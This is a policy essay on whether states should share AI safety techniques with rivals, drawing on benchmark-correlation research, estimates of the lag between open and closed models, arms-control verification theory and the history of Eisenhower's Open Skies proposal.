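The most systematic evidence is from 2024. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether tests of AI safety measure anything different from tests of general ability. They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They arranged the scores in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard statistical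 method, principal component analysis, then found the direction PC1 along which the models differed most. The capability score of model i is

capability score of i = (B · PC1)ᵢ

which is a weighted sum of the model's benchmark results. This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the models.

The researchers then compared the models' rankings on capability and on each safety test, with safety scores adjusted so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, 0% that they were unrelated, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other. The researchers counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

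| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers expert science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
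| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to general capability. The MT-Bench result fits the worry about RLHF, because a technique that makes people prefer a model's answers will probably make the model better at most things. The jailbreak result is more encouraging for anyone who wants to share safety work. More capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, so resistance seems to need separate work, and a method that improved it might not improve much else. (It could still be sensitive for another reason, if explaining the defence also explained the attack.)

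But these figures don't measure how much capability a rival gains from a safety technique. Ren and colleagues were worried about "safetywashing", in which companies make a model bigger and then present its better safety scores as progress on safety. They found that more capable models tend to score higher on certain safety tests, which doesn't mean that every method for raising those scores also raises capability. For example, a technique might correct common misconceptions without changing a model's ability at mathematics. To measure a capability externality directly, researchers would have to apply a technique to one model and test its general performance before and after.

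The choice of calibration measure matters too. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. Across the chat models, one common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. They differ because the Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A government looking only at the Brier score would think that calibration research was capability research.

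The results also describe models from 2024, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, and Ren and colleagues say that researchers should keep checking the relationship. They suspect that some older tests of resistance to misleading inputs once measured something distinct from general ability but later came to track it. OpenAI's 2026 figures suggest that the relationship could be changing for jailbreak resistance too, since the more capable Astra refused far more disguised requests for help with cyberattacks than GPT-5.6 Sol did. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and OpenAI had been working on Astra's safeguards, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result. But it is a reason not to rely on a two-year-old correlation when deciding what to share today.

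### Would a rival use safer AI more boldly?

A safety technique that doesn't improve a model's abilities could still make a rival more powerful if it made the rival more willing to use its AI. RAND sets out three ways more trustworthy Chinese AI could harm American interests. China could become a stronger competitor. Its army could deploy slightly safer but still unreliable systems, one of which could start a crisis. Wider civilian use could also lead to an accident large enough to spread beyond China's borders. American officials had a similar fear about helping Pakistan lock its nuclear weapons, because better control might have encouraged Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness.

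A shared safety technique increases the expected number of accidents only if use grows by a larger factor than the risk of each use falls. Suppose an army uses an AI system in 100 operations, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident, so it should expect one accident. A shared technique then halves the chance to 0.5%. If the army expands to 150 operations, it should expect 0.75 accidents, and everyone is safer. If it expands to 300, it should expect 1.5. In this example, expected accidents rise only if the army more than doubles its use, and RAND doesn't estimate how strongly a state would react.

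Some evidence suggests that safety problems do hold developers back. OpenAI delayed Astra, for example, and could presumably have moved faster with stronger protections from the start. But a company worried about its reputation may behave differently from an army worried about losing a war. A state that thinks it is falling behind might deploy unreliable systems anyway, in which case a shared safety technique would mostly just reduce accidents.

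The objection that sharing safety methods gives up military advantage is harder to answer, because reliability is valuable to an army even if nothing ever goes wrong. Choosing carefully what to share doesn't remove this problem. RAND accepts that even non-technical cooperation, such as on managing risks, could encourage a rival to use AI more boldly, though such cooperation would generally avoid leaking the most sensitive technical details. Anyone who finds this objection decisive would have to oppose almost any help that made a rival's AI safer, including help that kept accidents from spreading to their own country.

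### Would the rival find the technique anyway?

The usual reply to these worries is that secrecy only delays rivals, because Chinese researchers will probably make most of the same discoveries themselves. Past breakthroughs suggest that the delay can be quite short. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, took more than a year to match GPT-4. Four months after OpenAI's o1-preview introduced reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 became the first really capable open one, although it didn't fully catch up. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

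SemiAnalysis, a consultancy, thinks the gap between laboratories opens and closes in cycles. A leading laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, others work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next advance. On that view, the lead varies a lot around its average, and the leader would lose more by sharing a technique just after an advance than just before the others catch up.

Most current estimates put the lead at a matter of months. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result that put it at six to seven months for cyber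 capabilities.

These figures compare open models with closed ones, not one state with another. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, but America's Meta has also released open models, and China's Alibaba has shown signs of keeping more of its models closed. A separate Epoch AI comparison of the two countries found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a much smaller lead, according to Business Today (2026). It describes the performance gap as "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March. A small difference in scores can still represent several months of work, so the two estimates may conflict less than they seem to.

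Suppose a shared safety technique would raise a rival's AI by 2 points on Epoch AI's index, and the rival would otherwise have needed four months to discover it. (The 2 points are invented for illustration.) Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on the index since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. Sharing the technique would therefore narrow the gap by about 1.7 months of progress, roughly a quarter of a seven-month lead. This effect would disappear after four months, because the rival would have had the technique by then anyway.

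That calculation assumes that a month's lead is always worth the same, but RAND worries that it would be worth more if progress sped up. Epoch AI thinks this could happen because the leaders can run more of the best AI systems to do their own research. In April 2026 it said the effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

The lead in capability is also a poor guide to how long a particular technique would stay secret, because a country can know every important technique and still be behind if it has fewer chips. Epoch AI thinks computing power mainly determines who can compete at the frontier, and notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If that is right, sharing a safety technique would leave most of the American lead in place.

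Rivals can also learn by training their models on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way. About 4 billion can be enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning skill. Epoch AI roughly guesses that such copying can make a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several times smaller. Few safety papers are likely to help a rival that much, so a government that restricted them while companies kept selling access to their best models would leave the larger source of help available.

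The claim that rivals will find a technique anyway is most convincing for methods like RLHF, which improve the product, so every company has a commercial reason to look for them. Sharing these methods reduces the leader's advantage only slightly, but it also adds little safety, because the rival would soon have found them without help. Companies have less reason to look for a technique that only makes a model safer, and might take years to find it. Sharing it would give away little capability and could make the rival's AI safer much sooner.

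## When does openness cost a state more than it gains?

A state may accept that a rival will learn something from an exchange if it gets enough in return. Political scientists have studied this choice in arms control, where states often turn down agreements that would leave both sides better off. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of world output. Rivals could in principle negotiate the outcome their weapons would have produced and save the money, but they seldom do.

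An arms agreement that both sides want will fail if the inspections needed to rule out cheating would also give the inspecting side a military advantage, because the other side will refuse them. For example, a team that confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman, who built a mathematical model of this transparency–security trade-off, think the usual explanation for failed agreements, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, can't be the whole story. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, since they would find any forbidden weapon and neither side would have to trust the other.

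### The model

In the model, state B could arm and state A could monitor it. In each period, A offers B a share of what they are disputing. B decides whether to be open or closed to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to invest in arms. The investment may fail, in which case B has to try again. A may fail to detect an attempt to arm, but it never gets a false alarm. A can also take costly action against B, such as war, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If B succeeds in arming, it becomes stronger, and A has to offer it more from then on.

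Without an agreement, B arms, A either tolerates this or responds, and both waste resources. B also stays closed, because openness would make A better at fighting or outbuilding it. Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix that B isn't trying to hide its arming, which A expects anyway.

An agreement requires B to be open enough that cheating would probably fail, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It also requires that B not be so open that A would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. This is the security requirement.

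The symbols are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| τ_c | Chance that A detects an attempt to arm when B is closed to monitoring |
| τ_o | The same chance when B is open |
| δ | Weight that both states give to the next period compared with this one, less than 1 |
| 1/(1−δ) | Total value of what the states are dividing, over all periods, if each period is worth 1 |
| k | What B pays for one attempt to arm |
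| λ | Chance that the attempt succeeds |
| W_o^A | What A can expect from conflict if B is open when it starts |
| W_n^B | What B can expect from conflict once it has newly armed |
| V_c^B | What B can expect if there is no agreement and it is closed |
| V_p^B | What B can expect after A has caught it cheating |
| S | What the agreement is worth to both states together, beyond what they would get if it collapsed |

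The floor comes from B's temptation to cheat secretly. B will comply only if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W_n^B − V_p^B)

where τ is τ_c or τ_o, depending on whether B is closed or open. The right side is what B can expect to gain by cheating, minus the cost. The left side is the most that A can take away as punishment, multiplied by the chance that A finds out. A finds out if the attempt succeeds, because a newly armed B makes its strength known, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. The better the detection, the larger the left side, so there is some lowest value of τ at which cheating stops being worthwhile. If A can reach that value with its own satellites and spies, B can stay closed and the two can still have an agreement.

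The ceiling comes from what each state could get by abandoning the agreement openly:

1 + δW_o^A − k + δ[λW_n^B + (1−λ)V_c^B] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

A could start a conflict in the next period while B is still open, which is worth δW_o^A today. B could shut out the inspectors and then arm, which costs k now. In the next period, B has new weapons with probability λ, and otherwise it returns to having no agreement. The 1 at the start is the value of the current period, which the states have already divided by the time B can cheat. The right side is the total value the states can divide. If their payoffs from breaking the agreement add up to more than that total, no division can satisfy both states, and one of them will break the agreement.

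Rearranging the condition makes the ceiling easier to see:

W_o^A ≤ 1/(1−δ) + k/δ − λW_n^B − (1−λ)V_c^B

The right-hand side does not depend on how open B is, so it sets a fixed cap on A's gain from conflict. That gain rises as B becomes more open, and the ceiling is the most open B can be before the gain exceeds the cap. B would cheat at any level of openness below the floor, and A would take advantage of B at any level above the ceiling. If the floor is higher than the ceiling, every level of openness has at least one of these problems, so no agreement can work.

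Suppose, for illustration, that A would detect nothing without B's help and needs at least a 60% chance of detecting an attempt to arm, so B's openness, τ, must be at least 0.6. Suppose also that A's value from conflict starts at 4.0, rises steadily with openness, and must not exceed 4.9. If full openness would add 1 to that value, it equals 4.0 + τ and reaches 4.9 when τ is 0.9, so any openness between 0.6 and 0.9 supports an agreement. If full openness would add 2, the value equals 4.0 + 2τ and reaches 4.9 when τ is 0.45. B can't safely open any further, and A needs 0.6, so no agreement is possible.

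Two changes could make an agreement possible in the second case. A might buy better satellites and reach 0.6 without B's cooperation, or the two states might find a way of inspecting that reveals less. With these limits, an agreement becomes possible once full openness adds no more than 1.5, since 4.0 + 1.5 × 0.6 is exactly 4.9.

In the model, if openness gave A no advantage, the states would always reach an agreement, however tempted B was to cheat. With good enough monitoring, A would learn of any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. This is why Coe and Vaynman treat the trade-off as the main obstacle to arms control and distrust as a secondary one.

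How much monitoring an agreement needs depends partly on what it limits. A country skilled in nuclear technology could build a first bomb quickly, so a ban on all nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, where one extra would matter much less. How much monitoring a state can accept depends mostly on what other secrets are in the same place. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain the nuclear agreement with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Inspectors might learn what to bomb if they visited a military base, but at a civilian reactor they would learn little of use beyond whether Iran was complying.

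### Evidence from arms control

Between the world wars the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. The naval treaties signed at Washington and London therefore did not provide for inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, and countries with conscription could expand their armies fast, so limits on either would have required inspectors. The powers knew inspection could work, because the Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles.

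Britain refused inspections largely because they would have revealed how little war material it had. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. Ministers admitted in private that they feared looking weak to France, a friendly country. Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack, and a French inspector who saw the stores might have concluded that the guarantee was worthless.

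Weapons inspections in Iraq risked revealing how to reach Saddam Hussein. After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors tried to establish whether Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to fear of a coup. The United States was helping Saddam's opponents, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and he lived in palaces large enough to conceal weapons work. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed were at sites like these, and captured recordings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

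American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman believe that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings are good evidence that the fear was real. The claim about the war is harder to accept, because Iraq's plan to restart its programmes once sanctions ended gave it another reason not to let inspectors learn everything.

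The CIA described this trade-off early in the Cold War. Its *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* (1951) examined a plan for the two superpowers to count each other's forces, including atomic weapons, as a first step towards limiting them. The agency was convinced that the Soviet Union would act in bad faith, but thought the United States could gain more in the early phases because the Soviets already knew far more about America than Americans knew about them. The advantage might pass to the Soviets in later phases, which would cover more sensitive material.

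The CIA recommended that inspectors count weapons and record their types and sizes, but not examine technical specifications or performance in detail. It wanted to exclude the sensitive parts of research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons, because the United States was ahead in these areas. It accepted that American inspectors would learn less as a result. Passages that Coe and Vaynman quote from the full estimate also deal with "collateral" information, such as training standards and equipment upkeep. The same exchange could favour different sides on different subjects. The agency expected the United States to gain more collateral information, because Soviet society was so closed, but it expected Soviet inspectors to "gain heavily" from a detailed look at American atomic research.

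The best evidence that states can ease the trade-off comes from the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) in the 1980s. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers, often at night, and satellites could not keep track of them. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Soviet negotiators saw this as a way to study their other weapons. American officials then began to consider what Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar in American factories. Some called the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect even the plant that made the cereal. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspection completely.

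The two governments solved this problem by limiting inspections. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the 1987 treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages had different dimensions. American engineers developed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that could measure the second stage while the missile stayed in its canister. Inspectors could therefore tell whether a banned missile was leaving without learning the details of a permitted one. Both governments understood that some violations might go unnoticed, but the chance of detection was high enough to be acceptable. The treaty allowed each side to monitor one of the other's production sites continuously and to carry out other inspections that were still quite intrusive. The inspections also ended after a set period, which reduced the risk from long observation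 of military units, according to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023).

Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him. They thought the armed forces were mainly protecting themselves from embarrassment, and that inspection would barely affect the balance of power. By the following year, Soviet negotiators were offering to let inspectors inside the missile factories, although the Americans had asked only for access to the gates.

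### How much do these cases prove?

Coe and Vaynman chose settings that differed widely in period, weapon type and government type to see how broadly the theory applied. They say the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it doesn't show that the trade-off caused that spending. For Iraq and the interwar years, they considered nearly every agreement the states could have made. For the Cold War, they chose pairs of negotiations in which one failed and one succeeded.

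The paper uses officials' statements from the time to judge how severe the trade-off was. This is reasonable, but officials may complain about spying when they dislike an agreement for other reasons. According to the appendix, American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections that they would not have accepted themselves, expecting the Soviets to refuse and look bad. Private documents are more reliable, but internal Soviet ones are much scarcer than American ones. Some of the best-known Soviet refusals, such as the rejection of Open Skies, can therefore be interpreted in more than one way.

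Many earlier scholars blamed domestic politics for the lack of arms control agreements. In the United States, hawks thought weak monitoring would let the Soviets cheat, while doves were willing to accept it. Coe and Vaynman argue that this disagreement itself results from the trade-off. If inspections revealed nothing a rival could exploit, the two governments could adopt whatever level satisfied the most suspicious hawk. This accounts well for disputes over cheating, but not for objections to the limits themselves. When the superpowers discussed freezing their missile numbers in 1964, the Soviet Union objected to the inspections, but a freeze would also have left it with fewer weapons than the United States.

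The INF talks are also hard to separate from domestic politics. The sensor solved a technical problem, but it was Mikhail Gorbachev's government that decided the army's fears were exaggerated. It may have judged the risk small partly because it wanted a treaty. An army that hides its disorganisation from its own government is protecting itself. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out this motive because it treats each state as a single player.

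Coe and Vaynman reject some other explanations. One is that interwar governments limited offensive weapons and left defensive ones alone. Coe and Vaynman found little sign of this in the records, where each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive. Another is that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had weapons. They say Koblentz found no evidence for this and a good deal against it.

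The title of their article may also make arms control sound rarer than it has been. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen international nuclear agreements with verification requirements. Outside nuclear arms control, it finds only two major agreements with such requirements since the Second World War, one on chemical weapons and one on conventional forces in Europe. So the obstacle has been much greater for some technologies than for others, and the reasons are important for AI.

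### Is AI the kind of technology that states can inspect?

Vaynman and Volpe look for the reason in the technologies themselves, asking how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When the uses are hard to distinguish, a monitor has to look more closely to detect a violation, which raises the floor in Coe and Vaynman's model. Wide use lowers the ceiling, because an inspector who looks at one use learns about many others. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapons technologies by these two measures, splitting some into periods as the technology changed, which gave 29 cases.

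| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970. States faced few obstacles to limits. | Warships and combat aircraft. States relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology. States accepted intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones, and space technology since 1970. States agreed on almost nothing. |

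Nuclear technology shows that dual use alone doesn't prevent an agreement. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so outsiders need inspectors to tell which it is doing. But a nuclear plant is separate from the rest of a country's forces, so inspecting it reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspections would expose their nuclear industry to industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb, which would reduce the incentive to attack it.

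Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner of the table the "dead zone". Between 1978 and 1989 the superpowers tried and failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but by then both armed forces depended on satellites for many tasks, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures could create "an unacceptable risk". Of the five cases in this corner, only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

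Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. Military and civilian AI will probably look alike from the outside, so a monitor would need access to the systems' inner workings. States will use AI for so many purposes that even a limited look could reveal something about other forces or commercial products. Cyberattack capabilities have fit this pattern. OpenAI sold a restricted version of the same Astra model it had placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity, and a monitor could not have found a separate military system to inspect.

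The prediction is still an extrapolation. Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies, such as electricity, that only support or improve other weapons. They describe AI as an enabling technology for many other capabilities, so they would probably have excluded it by the same rule. The prediction also rests on only five cases. And the two studies explain one of the main Cold War successes differently. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites with making the first strategic arms agreement possible in 1972, after a similar freeze proposal failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe stress that by 1972 Soviet military missiles looked different from space rockets, which made them easier to identify whatever the quality of the satellites.

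Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that states could verify an agreement not to build superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think such a project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy, which would put it in the most favourable corner of the table. A state might one day run a project like that, with its own secret computing centre. But if companies reach superintelligence by improving the models they already sell, the project will look like ordinary business, and an inspector will have the same trouble as with Astra.

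Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states make agreements about behavior rather than capabilities when inspection isn't feasible. Other states can often see the effects of an attack even when they can't inspect the system behind it. But they find out only after the damage is done.

### Exchanges that verify no limit

All this work concerns agreements that set limits, but many exchanges about AI safety don't set any. For example, Britain's institute wasn't checking compliance with an agreement when it published its results from Zero Energy. Applying the model to such exchanges is an inference beyond what Coe and Vaynman tested.

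The most important difference from arms limits is that sharing safety information has no minimum level of openness. If a state has made no promise, its rival doesn't need a certain chance of catching it breaking one, and even a small amount of information may be useful. In the earlier example in which full openness added 2, the states could not agree on arms limits because they needed an openness of 0.6 and only 0.45 was safe. They could still have exchanged warnings that required an openness of 0.2. A trade-off severe enough to rule out a treaty may therefore still allow a modest exchange.

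A safety exchange offers a smaller benefit than an arms agreement, so it justifies less leakage. An arms agreement saves both sides the cost of an arms race, whereas a safety exchange gives them warnings and perhaps fewer accidents. Suppose, using invented figures, that sharing a warning about a dangerous fault would save a state $200 million in expected accident costs, because an accident abroad could spread, and that the information leaked would cost it $50 million. Explaining the full method behind the finding would raise the saving to $220 million and the cost of the leak to $150 million. Either version leaves the state better off than silence. But the method adds only $20 million of benefit for $100 million of cost, so the state should share the warning and withhold the method. The CIA followed similar reasoning in 1951 when it advised letting inspectors count weapons without studying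 how they worked.

The security requirement still applies, although the harm takes a different form. A rival that learns from an exchange would more likely use the information to catch up than to start a war. Coe and Vaynman's model covers this in part, since it treats counter-arming as a form of conflict. But it assumes that a state can protect itself again by refusing further monitoring. That may be true for the position of a mobile missile, which soon changes, but not for a training method, so a government should be more careful with know-how than the model suggests.

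A state may have to reveal sensitive information when the purpose of an exchange is to reassure a rival. If it says that its best model can't carry out a certain kind of attack, or that it has stopped training a dangerous system, the rival will want proof. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of earlier security agreements, lists the access that checking an AI agreement may require, including on-site inspections and access to code and data centres. That access could expose the state's other AI secrets, which are kept in the same places. Proving that a low test score is genuine may also mean revealing elicitation methods.

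Warnings about shared dangers often need much less proof than promises about a state's own systems, so the trade-off is likely to be milder for them. If one government tells another about a flaw in widely used software that AI systems have learned to exploit, the recipient can examine the software without access to anyone's model. Refusing to provide proof can also harm a state, as Iraq found. A government that keeps inspectors away from its AI because it is embarrassed to be far behind could look much like one hiding something dangerous.

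## Why did the Soviet Union treat Open Skies as spying?

An exchange of information can fail even if it sets no limit on anyone's weapons. In 1955 Soviet leaders dismissed Open Skies, President Dwight Eisenhower's plan for mutual aerial photography, as a way of gathering intelligence. American records from the time suggest that this view was largely correct.

### The offer and the answer

Eisenhower made the offer on 21 July at a summit in Geneva. His *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955) proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments". Each would then let the other photograph its territory from the air as much as it liked and study the pictures at home. He said this would protect both against a great surprise attack and make disarmament easier later. He did not offer to give up any weapons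 until both sides had a proven system of inspection.

Eisenhower had not formally consulted the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, and nobody had settled what the blueprint would contain. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1955-1956* (Condit, 1998) describes the plan the Chiefs wrote afterwards. They wanted a full account of all major land, sea and air forces, and the location of every military plant and installation. The two countries would exchange this information in stages, and observers on the ground and in aircraft would check each stage before the next began. By October, the plan started with a trial at a few bases and included a later step for inspecting the outside of weapons research centres. That step needed 35,738 inspectors, which the Chiefs soon worried was too many.

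At Geneva, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, first said that the proposal seemed to have real merit. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, contradicted him at the buffet that evening. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded the reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev argued that the plan would only help both countries' intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had, and would leave armaments unchanged or even let them grow. Eisenhower reminded Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, how much he would have valued good photographs of enemy positions during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev replied that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower said that the same knowledge would be reassuring in peacetime, but his example also showed why a general might want the photographs to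 plan an attack.

Later accounts made the exchange sound harsher. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records Eisenhower telling his advisers a week afterwards that Khrushchev had called the plan impractical and mainly propaganda. The best-known version, in which Khrushchev called it "a bald espionage plot", comes from Eisenhower's 1963 memoirs, as quoted in Boulden's *Open Skies* (1990). Bohlen, who was present as ambassador to Moscow, recorded a politer objection. Khrushchev even told Eisenhower that he believed him to be sincere.

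In public, Soviet leaders gave other reasons. Bulganin said in August that both countries were so large that either could hide anything from a camera. In September he complained that the plan left out American bases in other countries, and in October Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, said that aerial photography should come only in the last stage of disarmament. Bulganin's first objection is consistent with a fear of spying, because a photograph can miss a hidden weapon and still show where every airfield is.

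Spying was probably not the only Soviet objection. In 1956 the United States suggested testing the method in an area of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles with no sensitive military installations. A few ordinary units would be stationed there for the other side to inspect. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, still objected that the plan included no disarmament. The Soviet government had offered in May 1955 to accept foreign observers at fixed posts, where they could watch for dangerous concentrations of troops. These posts would have given some warning of an attack without giving the Americans a map of the whole country.

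### Equal terms, unequal gains

Both countries would have had the same right to photograph, but the United States would have learned far more. A foreigner could find out a good deal about American military bases from newspapers, maps and travel. The Soviet Union kept such information secret and restricted where foreigners could go. According to a memorandum in the CIA's files (1956), most of the photographs the United States had of the Soviet interior until the previous winter were German ones from 1943 and 1944, which covered only part of European Russia. In another memorandum, the heads of American intelligence on the Intelligence Advisory Committee called aerial photography the most practicable additional way to fill the gaps.

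Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union each have 100 important bases (the numbers are invented). The Soviet Union already knows where 90 of the American bases are, and the United States knows where 30 of the Soviet ones are. If both countries then photograph everything, the United States learns the locations of 70 more bases and the Soviet Union learns 10. The Soviet Union, as the more closed country, gives up seven times as much information as it receives, even though the agreement treats both countries alike.

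Eisenhower knew that the United States would gain more from Open Skies than the Soviet Union would. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Breakfast, President's Villa, Geneva* (1955), he told the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, the day before he made the offer that the Russians already knew where American installations were, so letting them fly over would do no harm. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also expected the United States to gain more. Nobody argued against the proposal at a meeting that evening, according to the diplomat Livingston Merchant's account in the State Department's *July 20, 1955*.

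The locations of Soviet bases mattered because American war plans relied on hitting them early. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower*, says that American defence policy assumed the United States might have to strike first with nuclear weapons and destroy enough to prevent a massive counterattack. Photographs would have improved the American target list. The Soviet Union might not have gained much warning in return, since General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bombers, said he could mount a surprise attack however many overflights there were.

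Soviet leaders also had weaknesses to hide. Peter Jones, who wrote a history of Open Skies, argues on the website The Page 99 Test (2014) that they refused mainly because they feared exposing these weaknesses. If he is right, the Soviet Union was keeping its rivals uncertain and therefore cautious, much as Britain did when it refused inspections between the wars. Accurate pictures could have shown Americans that they had less to fear than they thought, which would have calmed them but also made it easier to put pressure on Moscow.

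### What the U-2 and satellites changed

Refusing Open Skies protected Soviet secrets for only a short time. The U-2, an American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, began crossing the country in 1956, according to Prologue, the magazine of the American National Archives. The Cold War Museum quotes Eisenhower, at second hand, as saying he would give Open Skies "one shot" and fly the U-2 if the Soviets refused. If he did say so, the United States was going to fly over the Soviet Union either way, and Khrushchev's refusal gave up the Soviet flights he would have been allowed in return.

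Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May 1960 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. By then the United States was about to replace the planes with satellites, and the Soviet Union soon had its own. American Heritage, a history magazine, says that the two governments accepted Open Skies without signing anything, because both could have deployed weapons against satellites but decided that they had more to gain from watching each other.

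That comparison overlooks the cooperation Eisenhower's plan required. The Soviet Union would have had to help the Americans photograph its bases, but it had no practical way to stop satellites from photographing them. Satellites also let it take its own pictures without American consent. Once each side could see the other's airfields and missile sites, an agreement that relied on such pictures exposed little more.

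### What did Eisenhower want?

Historians disagree about whether the offer was sincere. *Cooperative Airborne Monitoring* names Walt Rostow and John Lewis Gaddis among those who think it was, and its author, Lindley, believes that Eisenhower wanted both countries to benefit. Rostow is not neutral, since he had led the panel of experts that came up with the idea. But Eisenhower's behaviour at Geneva supports Rostow's view. After Khrushchev refused the offer, Eisenhower kept trying to persuade him in private, where success would have had little propaganda value.

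Others think the United States made the offer expecting a refusal. Jonathan Tucker, whom Lindley also cites, calls it a public relations manoeuvre. Trachtenberg says that American officials assumed the Soviets would probably refuse something so one-sided, and that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles saw arms control mainly as public relations. Boulden similarly says that Dulles had doubts about Open Skies until he saw in it "drama and substance" at no risk to the United States. The experts' panel had wanted to test whether the Soviets were serious about disarmament. If they failed the test, the United States could spend more on weapons to protect a lead that the panel thought might shrink within five years.

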